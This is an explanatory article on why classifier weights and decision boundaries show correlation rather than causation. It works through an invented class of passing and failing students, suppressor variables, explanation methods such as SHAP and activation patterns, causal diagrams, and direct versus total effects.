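# Correlation and causation in reading a classifier's decision boundary

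## Predicting who passes and helping someone pass

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes using measurements called features. A bank can use one to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who probably will not, and a university can use one to identify students at risk of failing. Analysts usually fit the rule to past cases whose class they already know, then apply it to new ones. With two features, every case is a point on a plane, and the decision boundary is the line across that plane where the predicted class changes. With more features, the boundary has more dimensions, but it is still the set of inputs where the predicted class changes.

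People often want more from a good classifier than predictions. A refused applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, and a lecturer who can tell by mid-semester which students are likely to fail wants to prevent those failures. The decision boundary separates predicted fails from predicted passes, and simple geometry gives the shortest way across it. That route can be useless or harmful as advice even when the classifier is very accurate, because the boundary is based on how past cases turned out. Whether a student who crosses it on purpose ends up any better off depends on cause and effect.

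*Probes*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford's CS 221M (April 8, 2026), gives a simple example. The course introduces interpretability, the study of how machine learning models process information and why they produce their outputs. Professor X wants to help students pass their final exams. Students who pass tend to turn in more assignments and have higher average grades, and students who turn in more assignments also tend to get better grades. Professor X fits a logistic regression, a standard classifier that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. It predicts well, but the shortest path from the failing side of its boundary to the passing side runs towards higher grades and fewer assignments. Should Professor X therefore raise students' grades and have them turn in less work?

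### An invented class

The slides have a drawing of the two groups but no numbers, so the class described here is invented. Half of its students passed the final and half failed. Each student has a score for assignments turned in and a score for average grade, and within each group both scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, students who passed scored 1 higher on assignments and 2 higher on grade than those who failed. Within each group the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so students with higher grades than others in their group also tend to have turned in more assignments.

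For data of this shape no classifier can beat a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the average failer sits at zero on both scores, the best linear classifier is

log-odds of passing = −1.67 × assignments + 3.33 × grade − 2.5

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of passing. It is 0 when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. Logistic regression computes its weighted sum on this scale because the sum can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1. The two coefficients form the weight vector, w = (−1.67, 3.33).

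This classifier gets 86.8% of students right, compared with 84.1% for the best rule that uses grade alone and 69.1% for the best rule that uses assignments alone. Setting the negative weight on assignments to zero would misclassify another 27 students in every thousand, so the weight is not a fitting error. Among students with a grade of 1, one with an assignment score of 0.5 is exactly on the boundary, with a predicted 50% chance of passing. The predicted chance is 16% for a classmate who turned in one standard deviation more work and 84% for one who turned in one standard deviation less. Across the whole class, students who turn in more work are more likely to pass. More work predicts a lower chance of passing only among students with equal grades, because the two features are correlated.

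The gradient direction is the change of input that raises the classifier's score fastest for a step of a given length. For a linear classifier, it is the direction of w, perpendicular to the boundary, wherever the student starts. For the student on the boundary, a step of one unit in this direction raises the grade by 0.89 standard deviations and lowers the number of assignments turned in by 0.45. If a standard deviation were eight points of average grade and two assignments, that would mean about seven more points and one fewer assignment. The log-odds rise from 0 to 3.73, with a fifth of the rise coming from turning in fewer assignments, and the predicted chance of passing rises from 50% to about 98%.

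### Observing and intervening

Among students who reached that combination of grade and assignments in the ordinary course of the semester, about 98 in 100 passed. A student whom Professor X moves there may have a different chance of passing, depending on how Professor X raises the grade. If Professor X marks more leniently, the student goes into the exam knowing no more than before. If Professor X tutors the student every week, the student may know a good deal more. Both students land on the same point of the plane, and the classifier predicts 98% for both because it has no input for how they got there.

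Statisticians write the distinction as one between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)). P(y | x) is the probability of an outcome y among cases whose features happen to have the value x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to set the features to x. A logistic regression on past students estimates P(y | x), but Professor X needs P(y | do(x)). The two can be equal, but whether they are depends on how the features and the outcome came about, which cannot be determined from the classifier's accuracy.

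Stanford's *Causal Inference I*, a set of course notes, defines a cause by intervention: X causes Y if changing X, with everything else held fixed, would change Y. The notes give an example with the same structure as Professor X's. Across 1,272 American colleges, the average score on the SAT admissions test and graduates' median earnings ten years after enrolment have a correlation of 0.65, and each additional 100 points on the test goes with $5,148 more in earnings. This doesn't show that coaching applicants for the test would raise their earnings, because family wealth is a confounder, a common cause of both variables. Wealthy families pay for tutors and better schools, which raises scores, and they also supply connections and inheritances, which raise earnings. Family wealth could therefore produce some or all of the correlation even if the test score itself had no effect on income.

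Professor X's students may differ in many ways that affect both their coursework and their result on the final. A student who works evening shifts may hand in less homework and also have less time to revise. A student who already covered half the syllabus at school may get good grades and pass the final with little effort. In an experiment, Professor X could randomly choose who gets extra tutoring, which would spread such differences evenly over both groups on average. Past records lack this random assignment, and Stanford cautions that an analyst using them can never be sure of having accounted for every common cause.

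The lecture answers Professor X with "Correlation isn't causation!" and adds that probes do not inform causal interventions. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network, which is why the homework example is relevant to a course on interpretability. The slides also compare the regression with the difference in means, which is the average passer minus the average failer. In the invented class, this difference points towards more of both features.

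### Missed assignments in real courses

Correlations like Professor X's are easy to find. Bishop's University's *Submitting Assignments* groups 1,865 students at a Canadian university between fall 2012 and fall 2018 by the number of assignments they missed. Of those who missed none, 90.3% passed the course, compared with 41.6% of those who missed five.

| Assignments missed | Students | Average grade (%) | Passed the course (%) |
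| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 689 | 70.9 | 90.3 |
| 1 | 348 | 61.4 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 238 | 53.7 | 63.9 |
| 3 | 115 | 46.9 | 41.7 |
| 4 | 92 | 45.7 | 48.9 |
| 5 | 77 | 42.9 | 41.6 |

Nearly all of the fall in the pass rate comes with the first three missed assignments. After that, the groups are small and the pass rates vary irregularly. Of the 50 students who missed seven assignments, 44.0% passed, a higher rate than among those who missed five. Of the 75 who missed eleven or more, 25.3% passed.

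The outcome here is passing the course, whereas Professor X cares about the final exam. If assignments count towards the course grade, part of the link between turning them in and passing is arithmetic and would exist even if homework taught nobody anything. Two syllabuses from Bishop's show how assignments can count. Jones (2017), in *Math 431*, a topology course, made the final exam worth 100% of the grade by default. Students who wrote the mid-course test and got a positive mark on at least five of the six assignments were instead graded 25% on assignments, 25% on the test and 50% on the final if that gave them a higher grade. Jones (2014), in *Math 196*, a course for business students, had a similar rule that required eight assignments and used weights of 15%, 30% and 55%.

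Suppose the pass mark is 50, and a topology student gets 80 on assignments, 60 on the test and 44 on the final. The alternative scheme gives 57, a pass. If the same student had skipped two assignments, the final would have counted for everything and the grade would have been 44, a fail, even though the student knew just as much on exam day. Assignments could only help under these rules. If similar rules governed the courses in the Bishop's table, students who turned in nearly everything had two ways to pass and the rest had one, which explains some unknown part of the gap between 90.3% and 41.6%.

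Jones explains the topology rule in a footnote, saying that in past courses "doing the work is an excellent predictor of success" and that the scheme is therefore meant to encourage students to apply themselves. Jones, a working teacher, reasons as Professor X does, from a prediction to a policy. The policy may well be good, since practice at mathematics plausibly teaches mathematics. But past classes would look much the same if the keener and better-prepared students were simply the ones who handed in assignments. In that case, a rule that got the other students to hand in assignments might do little for their exam results.

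Each part of a course is bound to correlate with an overall score that contains it. One way to avoid this problem is to use the final exam alone as the outcome. *Predicting Grades* (2015) also does this, for a course in which homework made up 20% of the overall score, the midterm 25%, a project 15% and the final 40%. The midterm still had the highest correlation with the final of any single piece of earlier work.

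*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) gives more recent figures from eleven classes at a university in Wenzhou, China. The rank correlation between unsupervised homework and supervised final exams was 0.41 and 0.55 in two business calculus classes, 0.27 and 0.39 in two third-semester calculus classes, and between −0.18 and 0.52 in seven linear algebra classes. In nine of the eleven classes, the midterm correlated more strongly with the final than homework did. This roughly matches the invented class, where grade is a stronger feature than assignments.

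Wang and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to students letting AI tools do their homework. That is possible, but all the data are from 2025, so there is no earlier baseline to compare them with. Class averages for homework also ranged from 91 to nearly 100 out of 100, so the scores barely separate students. In linear algebra classes of 25 to 30 students, a correlation of −0.18 is hard to distinguish from zero.

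Real data can also show a minus sign like Professor X's. Kontur and Terry (2013), in *The benefits of completing homework for students with different aptitudes*, studied five semesters of an introductory course on electricity and magnetism at the United States Air Force Academy. They sorted students into four groups by their grades in earlier calculus and mechanics courses and fitted a line to exam scores against homework completion within each group. Comparing students with similar earlier grades is close to what the classifier does when it weighs assignments alongside grade. In the top group, students who did more homework scored higher on exams in all five semesters. In the two lower groups, those who did more homework scored lower in all five, and the correlation was statistically significant in four semesters for each group. In fall 2010, for example, the slope in the lowest group was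 −0.16, so ten more points of homework went with 1.6 fewer points on the exams.

Kontur and Terry take these slopes to indicate how much better students would have done had they completed more homework, and they conclude that telling struggling students to do more is counterproductive. Their preferred explanations are that the problems overloaded weaker students, or that lessons on magnetism interfered with what those students had learned about electricity. They looked for signs of copying and found none.

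A department that believed them could easily act on the finding by giving less course credit for homework. *How different incentives affect homework completion in introductory physics courses* (2013) reports that average completion rose almost in a straight line with the credit offered, reaching about 80 to 85% when homework was worth a tenth of the grade, so cutting the credit would probably reduce the amount of homework done. It is much less clear whether exam scores in the lower groups would then rise. The cadets decided how many problems to do, and a new subject can be much harder for one cadet than for another with the same earlier grades. If the struggling cadet worked through every problem and the other skipped half of them, the slope would be negative even though the homework was helping both.

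## How correlated features tilt a decision boundary

The weight on assignments in Professor X's classifier is negative because of how far apart passing and failing students are on assignments, how far apart they are on grade, and how strongly the two scores correlate within each group. None of these measures whether homework helps students learn.

### Where the minus sign comes from

To classify a student, compare how common that student's pair of scores is among passers with how common it is among failers. If a group's scores follow a two-dimensional bell curve with average μ, the density at a point x is proportional to

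exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how the features vary together among members of the same class. For the invented class, it has 1 on the diagonal (the variance of each score) and 0.8 off the diagonal. Σ⁻¹ is its matrix inverse. The expression after the −½ is a squared distance from x to the group's average, in which common kinds of deviation count for less. When the scores are positively correlated, a student who is above average on both is closer to the average by this measure than one who is above on one and below on the other by the same amounts.

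Since half of the class passed, the log-odds of passing are half the squared distance to the average failer minus half the squared distance to the average passer. Both squared distances contain the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels because the two groups share one Σ. This leaves a linear rule:

log-odds = wᵀx + b, where w = Σ⁻¹Δ

Δ is the difference in means, here (1, 2), and the constant b puts the boundary through the midpoint between the two group means. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis. With enough students, logistic regression on data like this arrives at the same weights without calculating Σ. If the groups had different covariances, the squared terms would not cancel and the boundary would be a curve.

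For two features with a standard deviation of 1, multiplying out the matrix gives

weight on assignments = (assignment gap − correlation × grade gap) / (1 − correlation²)

weight on grade = (grade gap − correlation × assignment gap) / (1 − correlation²)

With the student numbers, the weight on assignments is (1 − 0.8 × 2) / 0.36 = −1.67 and the weight on grade is (2 − 0.8 × 1) / 0.36 = 3.33. The denominator is always positive, so the weight on assignments is negative whenever the assignment gap (here 1) is smaller than the correlation times the grade gap (here 1.6). The same condition holds for features on other scales if both gaps are measured in standard deviations.

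The next table keeps the group averages as they are and varies only the correlation within the groups.

| Correlation within groups | Weight on assignments | Weight on grade | Students classified correctly (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 86.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 1.87 | 84.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 84.1 |
| 0.8 | −1.67 | 3.33 | 86.8 |
| 0.9 | −4.21 | 5.79 | 91.3 |

In every row, students who passed turned in one standard deviation more assignments than those who failed. When the correlation between grade and assignments is 0, the two scores are separate evidence and the best classifier adds them. At 0.5, assignments add no information beyond the grade. Above 0.5, the best classifier gives assignments a negative weight. It is exactly as accurate at 0.8 as at 0, although the weight on assignments is negative at 0.8 and positive at 0.

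Subtracting the assignments score helps because, among students with the same grade, those who fail turned in more work on average. For example, passers with a grade of 1 are one standard deviation below the average passer's grade. Since the two scores correlate at 0.8, these students' assignments scores average 0.8 below the passers' mean, at 0.2. Failers with a grade of 1 are one standard deviation above the average failer's grade, and their assignments scores average 0.8. The failers' average is therefore 0.6 higher, and the gap is the same at every grade.

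The weights on assignments and grades are in the ratio of −1 to 2, so the classifier in effect ranks students by grade minus half their assignment score. Subtracting half the assignment score shrinks the gap between the groups from 2 to 1.5, which alone would make them harder to separate. But it also shrinks the spread within each group from 1 to 0.67, because much of what makes grades vary within a group also makes assignment scores vary. Perhaps some tutors accept late work and mark generously, which raises both scores without leaving the student better prepared. The gap measured in standard deviations therefore rises from 2 to 2.24, and the classifier misclassifies fewer students.

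### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose now that passers and failers turned in the same amount of work on average, with everything else unchanged. Assignments alone would then predict who passes no better than a coin toss. Yet their weight in the formula is −4.44, far larger in magnitude than before, and the classifier gets 95.2% of students right, against 84.1% for grade alone. Assignments are now more useful to the classifier because subtracting them removes noise from the grade without shrinking the average gap between passers and failers.

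A feature like this is called a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. In the original class, the classifier uses assignments in much the same way, although they are not a pure suppressor because they also predict passing when used alone.

The standard demonstration comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

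x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose the first channel, x₁, is the signal plus noise, and the second, x₂, is the same noise alone. The weight vector w = (1, −1) predicts the signal perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = signal. Both channels get weights of the same size, although the second contains none of the signal. In a second example, the class averages differ by 3 on the first channel and not at all on the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. The second channel gets the larger weight, this time with a positive sign, although it does not predict the class on its own. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

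Neither the size nor the sign of a weight therefore shows how a feature relates to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon who used a map of classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and miss tissue that was involved in it.

Suppressors are easy to confuse with confounders, since both can receive a large weight without the feature next to them causing anything. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, separate them with two causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from cause to effect and Y is the outcome:

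confounder X₂: X₁ ← X₂ → Y

suppressor X₂: X₂ → X₁ ← Y

A confounder, like family wealth in the college example, correlates with the outcome, Y, by itself. A suppressor, X₂, affects only the other feature, X₁, which Y also influences. X₂ correlates with Y only among cases with equal values of X₁. Statisticians call X₁ in this diagram a collider.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) considers patients who ate breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. In its simplified formula, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and breakfast has no effect on who has it. For a reading of 135, the formula implies a 66% chance of diabetes if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate but only a 0.3% chance if the patient ate 100, because the larger breakfast already accounts for the high reading.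 A good classifier must therefore give breakfast a negative weight. Someone who interpreted that weight as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that a bigger breakfast protects against diabetes.

### What explanation methods do with a suppressor

People who use a complicated classifier rarely look at its raw weights. They use explainable AI methods, which try to show why a model gives the outputs it does, often by assigning each feature an importance score. Wilming and colleagues derived algebraically what a range of these methods give for a two-feature problem in which the second feature is a pure suppressor. The best classifier for this problem is w = Σ⁻¹Δ, as it was for the students.

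The gradient equals the weights, so the suppressor gets a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a series of values, averages the model's output over the other feature as it occurs in the data, and shows how the average changes. For the suppressor, the plot is a line whose slope is the weight. SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features, also gives the suppressor a non-zero share. In its usual form, the share for a linear model is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. In Professor X's class, a student who turned in one standard deviation more work than the class average would see "assignments: −1.67" in the explanation.

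Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across all cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling a suppressor makes them worse because the noise no longer cancels. In the invented class, shuffling assignments lowers the classifier's accuracy from 86.8% to 80.9%, below the 84.1% that grade alone would give.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's decision. For a linear classifier, that change runs along w, so it includes a change to the suppressor. The average failing student in the invented class would learn that a grade 0.6 higher and an assignment score 0.3 lower would have been just enough for a predicted pass. This is true of the classifier, but Wilming and colleagues warn that someone could wrongly conclude from such an explanation that the suppressor correlates with the decision or even causes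 it.

A suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem. A few of the methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, and all of those used the correlations in the training data as well as the model.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, ran the corresponding experiment on larger inputs. They generated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. A class-related signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covered the whole image. The upper right corner held no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The team trained linear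 classifiers at five signal strengths and scored how well each explanation method ranked the signal pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right, but permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case, scored only about 0.6. Permutation importance gave the corner with only the distractor much more importance than the corner with only the signal. SHAP did moderately well. The methods that scored close to perfect all used the covariance of the training data.

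The result depends heavily on what counts as a right answer. The benchmark defines an important pixel as one that is statistically associated with the class, which gives methods that measure association a large advantage over methods that measure influence on the model. Wilming and colleagues defend this definition by arguing that people who hear that a feature is important usually assume such an association. They don't claim that the scores apply to other data, and they say it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

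### Turning weights back into a pattern

The remedy that Haufe and colleagues propose starts from the difference between extracting a signal and describing where it appears. A weight vector is a filter. It has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise at the same time, and a single weight doesn't reveal which of the two jobs it is doing. An activation pattern instead gives the strength and sign with which the extracted signal shows up in each feature. For a classifier with a single score, it is proportional to

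a = Cov(x) w

Cov(x) is the covariance of the features over both classes together. Multiplying it by w gives the covariance between each feature and the classifier's score.

For the students, Cov(x) has variances of 1.25 for assignments and 2 for grade, and a covariance of 1.3 between them. These are larger than the values in Σ because they include the distance between the two groups. The two entries of the pattern are

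assignments: 1.25 × (−1.67) + 1.3 × 3.33 = 2.25

grade: 1.3 × (−1.67) + 2 × 3.33 = 4.5

The pattern is (2.25, 4.5), which is 2.25 times the difference in means, Δ = (1, 2). The pattern is always a multiple of Δ when the two groups are equally large and share a covariance Σ, because Cov(x) then equals Σ + ¼ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying Σ by w = Σ⁻¹Δ gives Δ, and multiplying ¼ΔΔᵀ by w adds a further multiple of Δ. The minus sign in the weights does not appear in the pattern, and in the two-channel brain example the second channel correctly gets zero.

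This corrects one misreading. After looking at the pattern, Professor X would no longer believe that students who turn in less homework tend to do better. But the pattern shows only association, and a confounder can easily be associated with the outcome too.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) accept this limit. They ask that a method assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They treat this condition as necessary for most uses of explanations, but they don't call it sufficient. Their suppressor examples show why. In these examples the outcome influences x₁, so x₁ is strongly associated with it and the pattern rightly highlights x₁. But changing x₁ would not change the outcome, just as a diabetic who lowers a glucose reading by skipping breakfast still has diabetes.

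### In defence of the weight

One could also reply that the weights were never wrong. The classifier does subtract 1.67 from the log-odds for every additional standard deviation of assignments. Someone who wants to know how it will score the next student needs that number, and the pattern would give the wrong answer. "Important" also doesn't have to mean "associated with the outcome". A developer deciding which measurements to stop collecting should keep a suppressor, because the classifier gets worse without it.

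The activation pattern can also mislead readers about which features the model uses. A classifier with w = (0, 1) uses only grade, but its activation pattern on the same students is (1.3, 2). Assignments appear to matter about two thirds as much as grade because the two features are correlated.

Wilming and colleagues concede in their benchmark paper that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but they argue that even this influence is hard to interpret without the training data. In the 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues apply the point to a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model might use the attribute to raise or lower applicants' scores because it was linked to job performance in the training data. Or it might use the attribute to remove a difference between the sexes from another measurement, which would make the final score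 less dependent on sex. A regulator would want to know which is happening, but a non-zero weight is consistent with both.

The question of whether a model "uses" a feature has two answers here. In the example with x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, a stronger heartbeat changes both channels equally and leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged. If someone instead edits only the recorded value of x₂, the output changes by the full amount of the edit. The weight correctly predicts the second result, but only the first kind of change occurs in the data. So w, rather than the pattern, describes the model's arithmetic, but it would be wrong to use w to describe the students.

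### Curved boundaries

Most modern classifiers are nonlinear, but near any single input, a smooth classifier behaves almost like a linear one whose weights are the gradient at that input. The gradient can therefore put weight on suppressors, just as a linear classifier can.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give a small example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. The class is positive if two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign, and negative otherwise. The classifier sees x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. The best score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁ × s₂. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At a point where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −0.5, this is (−0.5, 1, 1.5), so the largest local weight is on x₃, which contains only noise.

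Their method, PatternLocal, applies the activation pattern to a neighbourhood. It fits a linear approximation to the classifier around the case in question, giving nearby training cases more weight, and calculates how each feature varies with the approximation's output among those cases. In the example, the suppressor's covariance with the output is the variance of d multiplied by (w₁ − w₂ + w₃). That sum is zero for every gradient of this classifier, so x₃ gets no importance.

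However, the calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, and these change when nearby cases are given more weight. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighted cases spread out about equally in every direction, regardless of the noise in the full data. Multiplying the gradient by such a covariance doesn't change its direction, so the suppressor reappears. The neighbourhood must be wide enough to show how the noise is correlated and narrow enough for a linear approximation to hold, and a size that meets both conditions may not always exist.

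Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 64 × 64 images in which shapes made of four blocks indicated the class. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and also when the shapes could move and rotate against uncorrelated noise. With moving shapes and correlated noise, two simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the classifier at all, did as well or better. The shapes had sharp outlines, which the filters picked up. On brain scans with artificial lesions that lacked clear edges, the filters failed in the examples shown, while PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did.

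The team tuned every method's settings against the known correct answer. That makes the comparison fair, but someone explaining a real classifier has no such answer. PatternLocal also needs training data close to each case. It assumes that a given position in the input means roughly the same thing across cases, which is more realistic for standardised medical scans than for holiday photographs.

The edge filters point to another possible source of error. *Feature salience* (2026) examines whether explanation methods for images respond to eye-catching structure, such as the sharp edges of a watermark, even when it carries no information about the class. If they do, removing suppressors would fix only part of the problem.

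Scoring features one at a time can also fail when the boundary is curved. Martin and Haufe use an outcome that is the product of two independent features. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither is associated with the outcome by itself, but together they determine it completely. Testing each feature separately for association would discard both. However, analyzing features together is what produced the misleading minus sign for breakfast.

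They propose changing how the other features enter the calculation. Ordinary Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, compare predictions with and without a feature while the other features take their observed values. The modified version sets the other features by intervention, do(x). If someone sets the glucose reading from outside, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast stops carrying information about diabetes and its importance falls to zero. The feature under study is still only observed, which is why glucose keeps its positive score even though lowering it does not cure diabetes.

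To calculate any of this, an analyst has to know which variables cause which, and Martin and Haufe also assume that the causal diagram includes every common cause. Professor X has no such diagram, and the gaps and the correlation that determine w are compatible with more than one diagram.

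## Why the same data can support opposite advice

At least three causal diagrams fit Professor X's class. They all produce students with the same averages, spreads and correlations, but depending on the diagram, homework helps, hurts or does nothing.

### Three accounts of one class

One possibility is that preparation before the course decides who passes. Half of the students arrive well prepared and pass, and the rest fail. Prepared students also turn in more homework and get better grades, which accounts for the gaps between the groups. Generous tutors push both scores up, so the two also rise and fall together within each group. The causal diagram is

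preparation → pass

homework ← preparation → grade

homework ← tutor → grade

No arrow leaves homework or grade. Forcing either of them up or down would leave every exam result as it was.

Alternatively, homework and grade might each act on passing without acting on each other:

homework → pass ← grade

homework ← tutor → grade

Perhaps homework takes up evenings that students would otherwise spend revising, and a good grade gets a student into a review class. The tutors' habits still make the two scores vary together, but the habits affect the exam only through those scores. Each student's chance of passing follows the classifier's formula, and luck on the day determines whether the student passes. One more unit of homework (a standard deviation within either group) lowers the log-odds of passing by 1.67 if the grade stays the same.

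Or homework might also raise grades:

homework → grade → pass

homework → pass

This diagram needs no hidden cause. Students choose how much to turn in, the practice improves their grades, and both scores act on the exam as before. Across the whole class, homework and grade have a covariance of 1.3 and homework has a variance of 1.25, so the average grade rises by 1.3 / 1.25 = 1.04 for each unit of homework. If homework causes that rise, one more unit changes a student's log-odds by

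−1.67 + 1.04 × 3.33 = +1.80

The 1.04 is an average. The slope is slightly steeper for students who do a moderate amount of homework than for those who do very little or a lot.

The records are the same in every case because the formula gives the true share of passers at each combination of scores. Who passes can be settled first, with each student's scores depending on whether they are in the passing group, or the scores can come first and lead to passes in the proportions the formula gives. The table shows what would happen if Professor X intervened. The average homework score is now 0.5, and setting everyone's homework score to 0.5 would give a pass rate of 50% under any of the accounts.

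| Account | One more unit of homework (log-odds) | One more unit of grade (log-odds) | Pass rate with everyone's homework set to 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation decides | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Separate effects | −1.67 | +3.33 | 38% |
| Homework raises grades | about +1.80 | +3.33 | 73% |

Test accuracy cannot show which of these rows is correct, because the best classifier and its accuracy on new students are the same in all three. A million more records would make the estimates of the weights more precise, but all three accounts would still fit the data.

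Data can sometimes rule out a causal diagram. *Reflection on modern methods*, an article on regression models for prognosis and intervention, points out that a causal diagram implies that certain variables are independent of each other, which analysts can check. Homework, grade and passing alone don't allow such a check, because each pair remains correlated even among students with the same value of the third. A record of each tutor's generosity would help. If homework and grade affect passing separately, a tutor's generosity should add nothing to the prediction once both scores are known. If preparation determines who passes, then among students with equal scores, those with generous tutors should pass less often, because generosity accounts for part of their scores that would otherwise be evidence of preparation.

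Professor X's plan to raise grades and reduce homework is good advice if the two features act separately. The student on the boundary would then go from a 50% chance of passing to about 98%. If homework raises grades, the plan would still work, but only if Professor X found another way to raise the grade while reducing homework. Just cutting that student's homework by 0.45 and letting the grade follow would lower the chance of passing to about 30%.

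### Direct and total effects

When homework raises grades, −1.67 is the direct effect of homework, meaning its effect with grades held fixed. Measuring it would require giving a student more homework while keeping the grade from changing. The total effect, about +1.80, also includes the effect homework has by raising grades. A professor considering assigning more homework usually wants the total effect, because grades will be free to change.

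Admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 show how easily correlation and causation get mixed up. Rafalab's *Association Is Not Causation*, a textbook chapter, gives the data for six majors. Overall, these majors admitted 44% of the men who applied and 30% of the women. In five of the six, the gap was at most five points, and in the other, 82% of women were admitted compared with 62% of men. Women had applied less often than men to the two majors that admitted more than half of their applicants.

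An applicant's choice of major is better seen as a step on the path from sex to admission, like grade on the path from homework to passing, because the choice cannot affect the applicant's sex. The chapter instead calls the selectivity of the major a confounder. The overall gap of 14 points corresponds to a total effect, and the gaps within majors correspond to a direct effect. Investigating the admissions committees requires the gaps within majors, and explaining why so few women got in also requires the overall gap and the reasons women and men applied to different majors.

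Direct and total effects may have opposite signs in real data too. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) looked at house prices in 506 suburban areas of Boston. Prices tended to rise with distance from the city's employment centres. Zhao and Hastie then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. When they varied the distance while keeping an area's other recorded attributes the same, predicted prices fell with distance, mainly very close to the centres. Their explanation is that people will pay to live near work, but central districts have other features, such as more crime, that lower prices.

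When the outcome is a probability, a change in log-odds can be smaller for the class than for an individual student. If homework raises grades, one more unit adds about 1.8 to an individual student's log-odds, but the class pass rate goes from 50% to 73%, a rise of only 1.0 in log-odds. Under separate effects, the individual change is −1.67 and the class change is −0.48. The class changes are smaller because many students are so likely to pass or fail that a shift of 1.8 hardly changes their probability. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility, and it can make two correct analyses of the same effect look inconsistent even without confounding.

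### Reading every coefficient as a total effect

Medical papers often have a second table that lists every coefficient from one regression. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of interpreting all of these coefficients as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with smoking and age as confounders. In their diagram, age affects smoking, and both affect HIV infection and stroke. A regression with all three gives a total effect for HIV. The smoking coefficient is only a direct effect, because it leaves out any effect smoking has on stroke by making HIV infection more likely. The age coefficient leaves out the effects of age through smoking and through HIV infection.

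Professor X's weight vector has the same problem. If homework raises grades, the 3.33 on grade is a total effect, because grade affects passing only directly in that diagram. The −1.67 on homework is only a direct effect. A reader who treats both weights as advice would be right about grades and wrong about homework.

*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* describes a longer chain, in which education affects occupation, occupation affects income, and all three affect health. When one regression includes all three, the coefficient for income is income's total effect on health. The coefficient for occupation excludes occupation's effect through income, and the coefficient for education excludes education's effect through occupation and income. If education improved health only by getting people better jobs and higher pay, its coefficient would be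 zero, and a careless reader might conclude that schooling does nothing for health.

Hidden causes can also bias some coefficients but not others. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured factor that affects smoking and stroke but has no direct link to HIV. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every path between this factor and HIV. The smoking coefficient is now confounded, and the age coefficient is wrong too, because smoking is a collider between age and the hidden factor, so adjusting for it makes those two correlate. An analyst therefore can't assume that adjustments suited to one variable also suit the others.

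They recommend either reporting only the effect that the model was designed to estimate or fitting a separate model for each effect of interest. They also ask whether anyone could carry out the intervention that a direct effect describes. Holding a person's smoking and HIV status fixed for a decade to isolate the effect of ageing would be unethical for smokers and impractical for many others. Holding a student's grade fixed while the homework improves is easier, but few professors would want to do it. *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy* (Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues, 2018) found that the fallacy was still common five years later.

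### When the effect looks like the cause

An analyst can also get the direction of causation backwards. Zhao and Hastie give an example in which hours of study determine a student's grade. A teacher can use a regression to estimate hours from grades, perhaps quite accurately, but giving a student a few extra points does not change how long the student studied.

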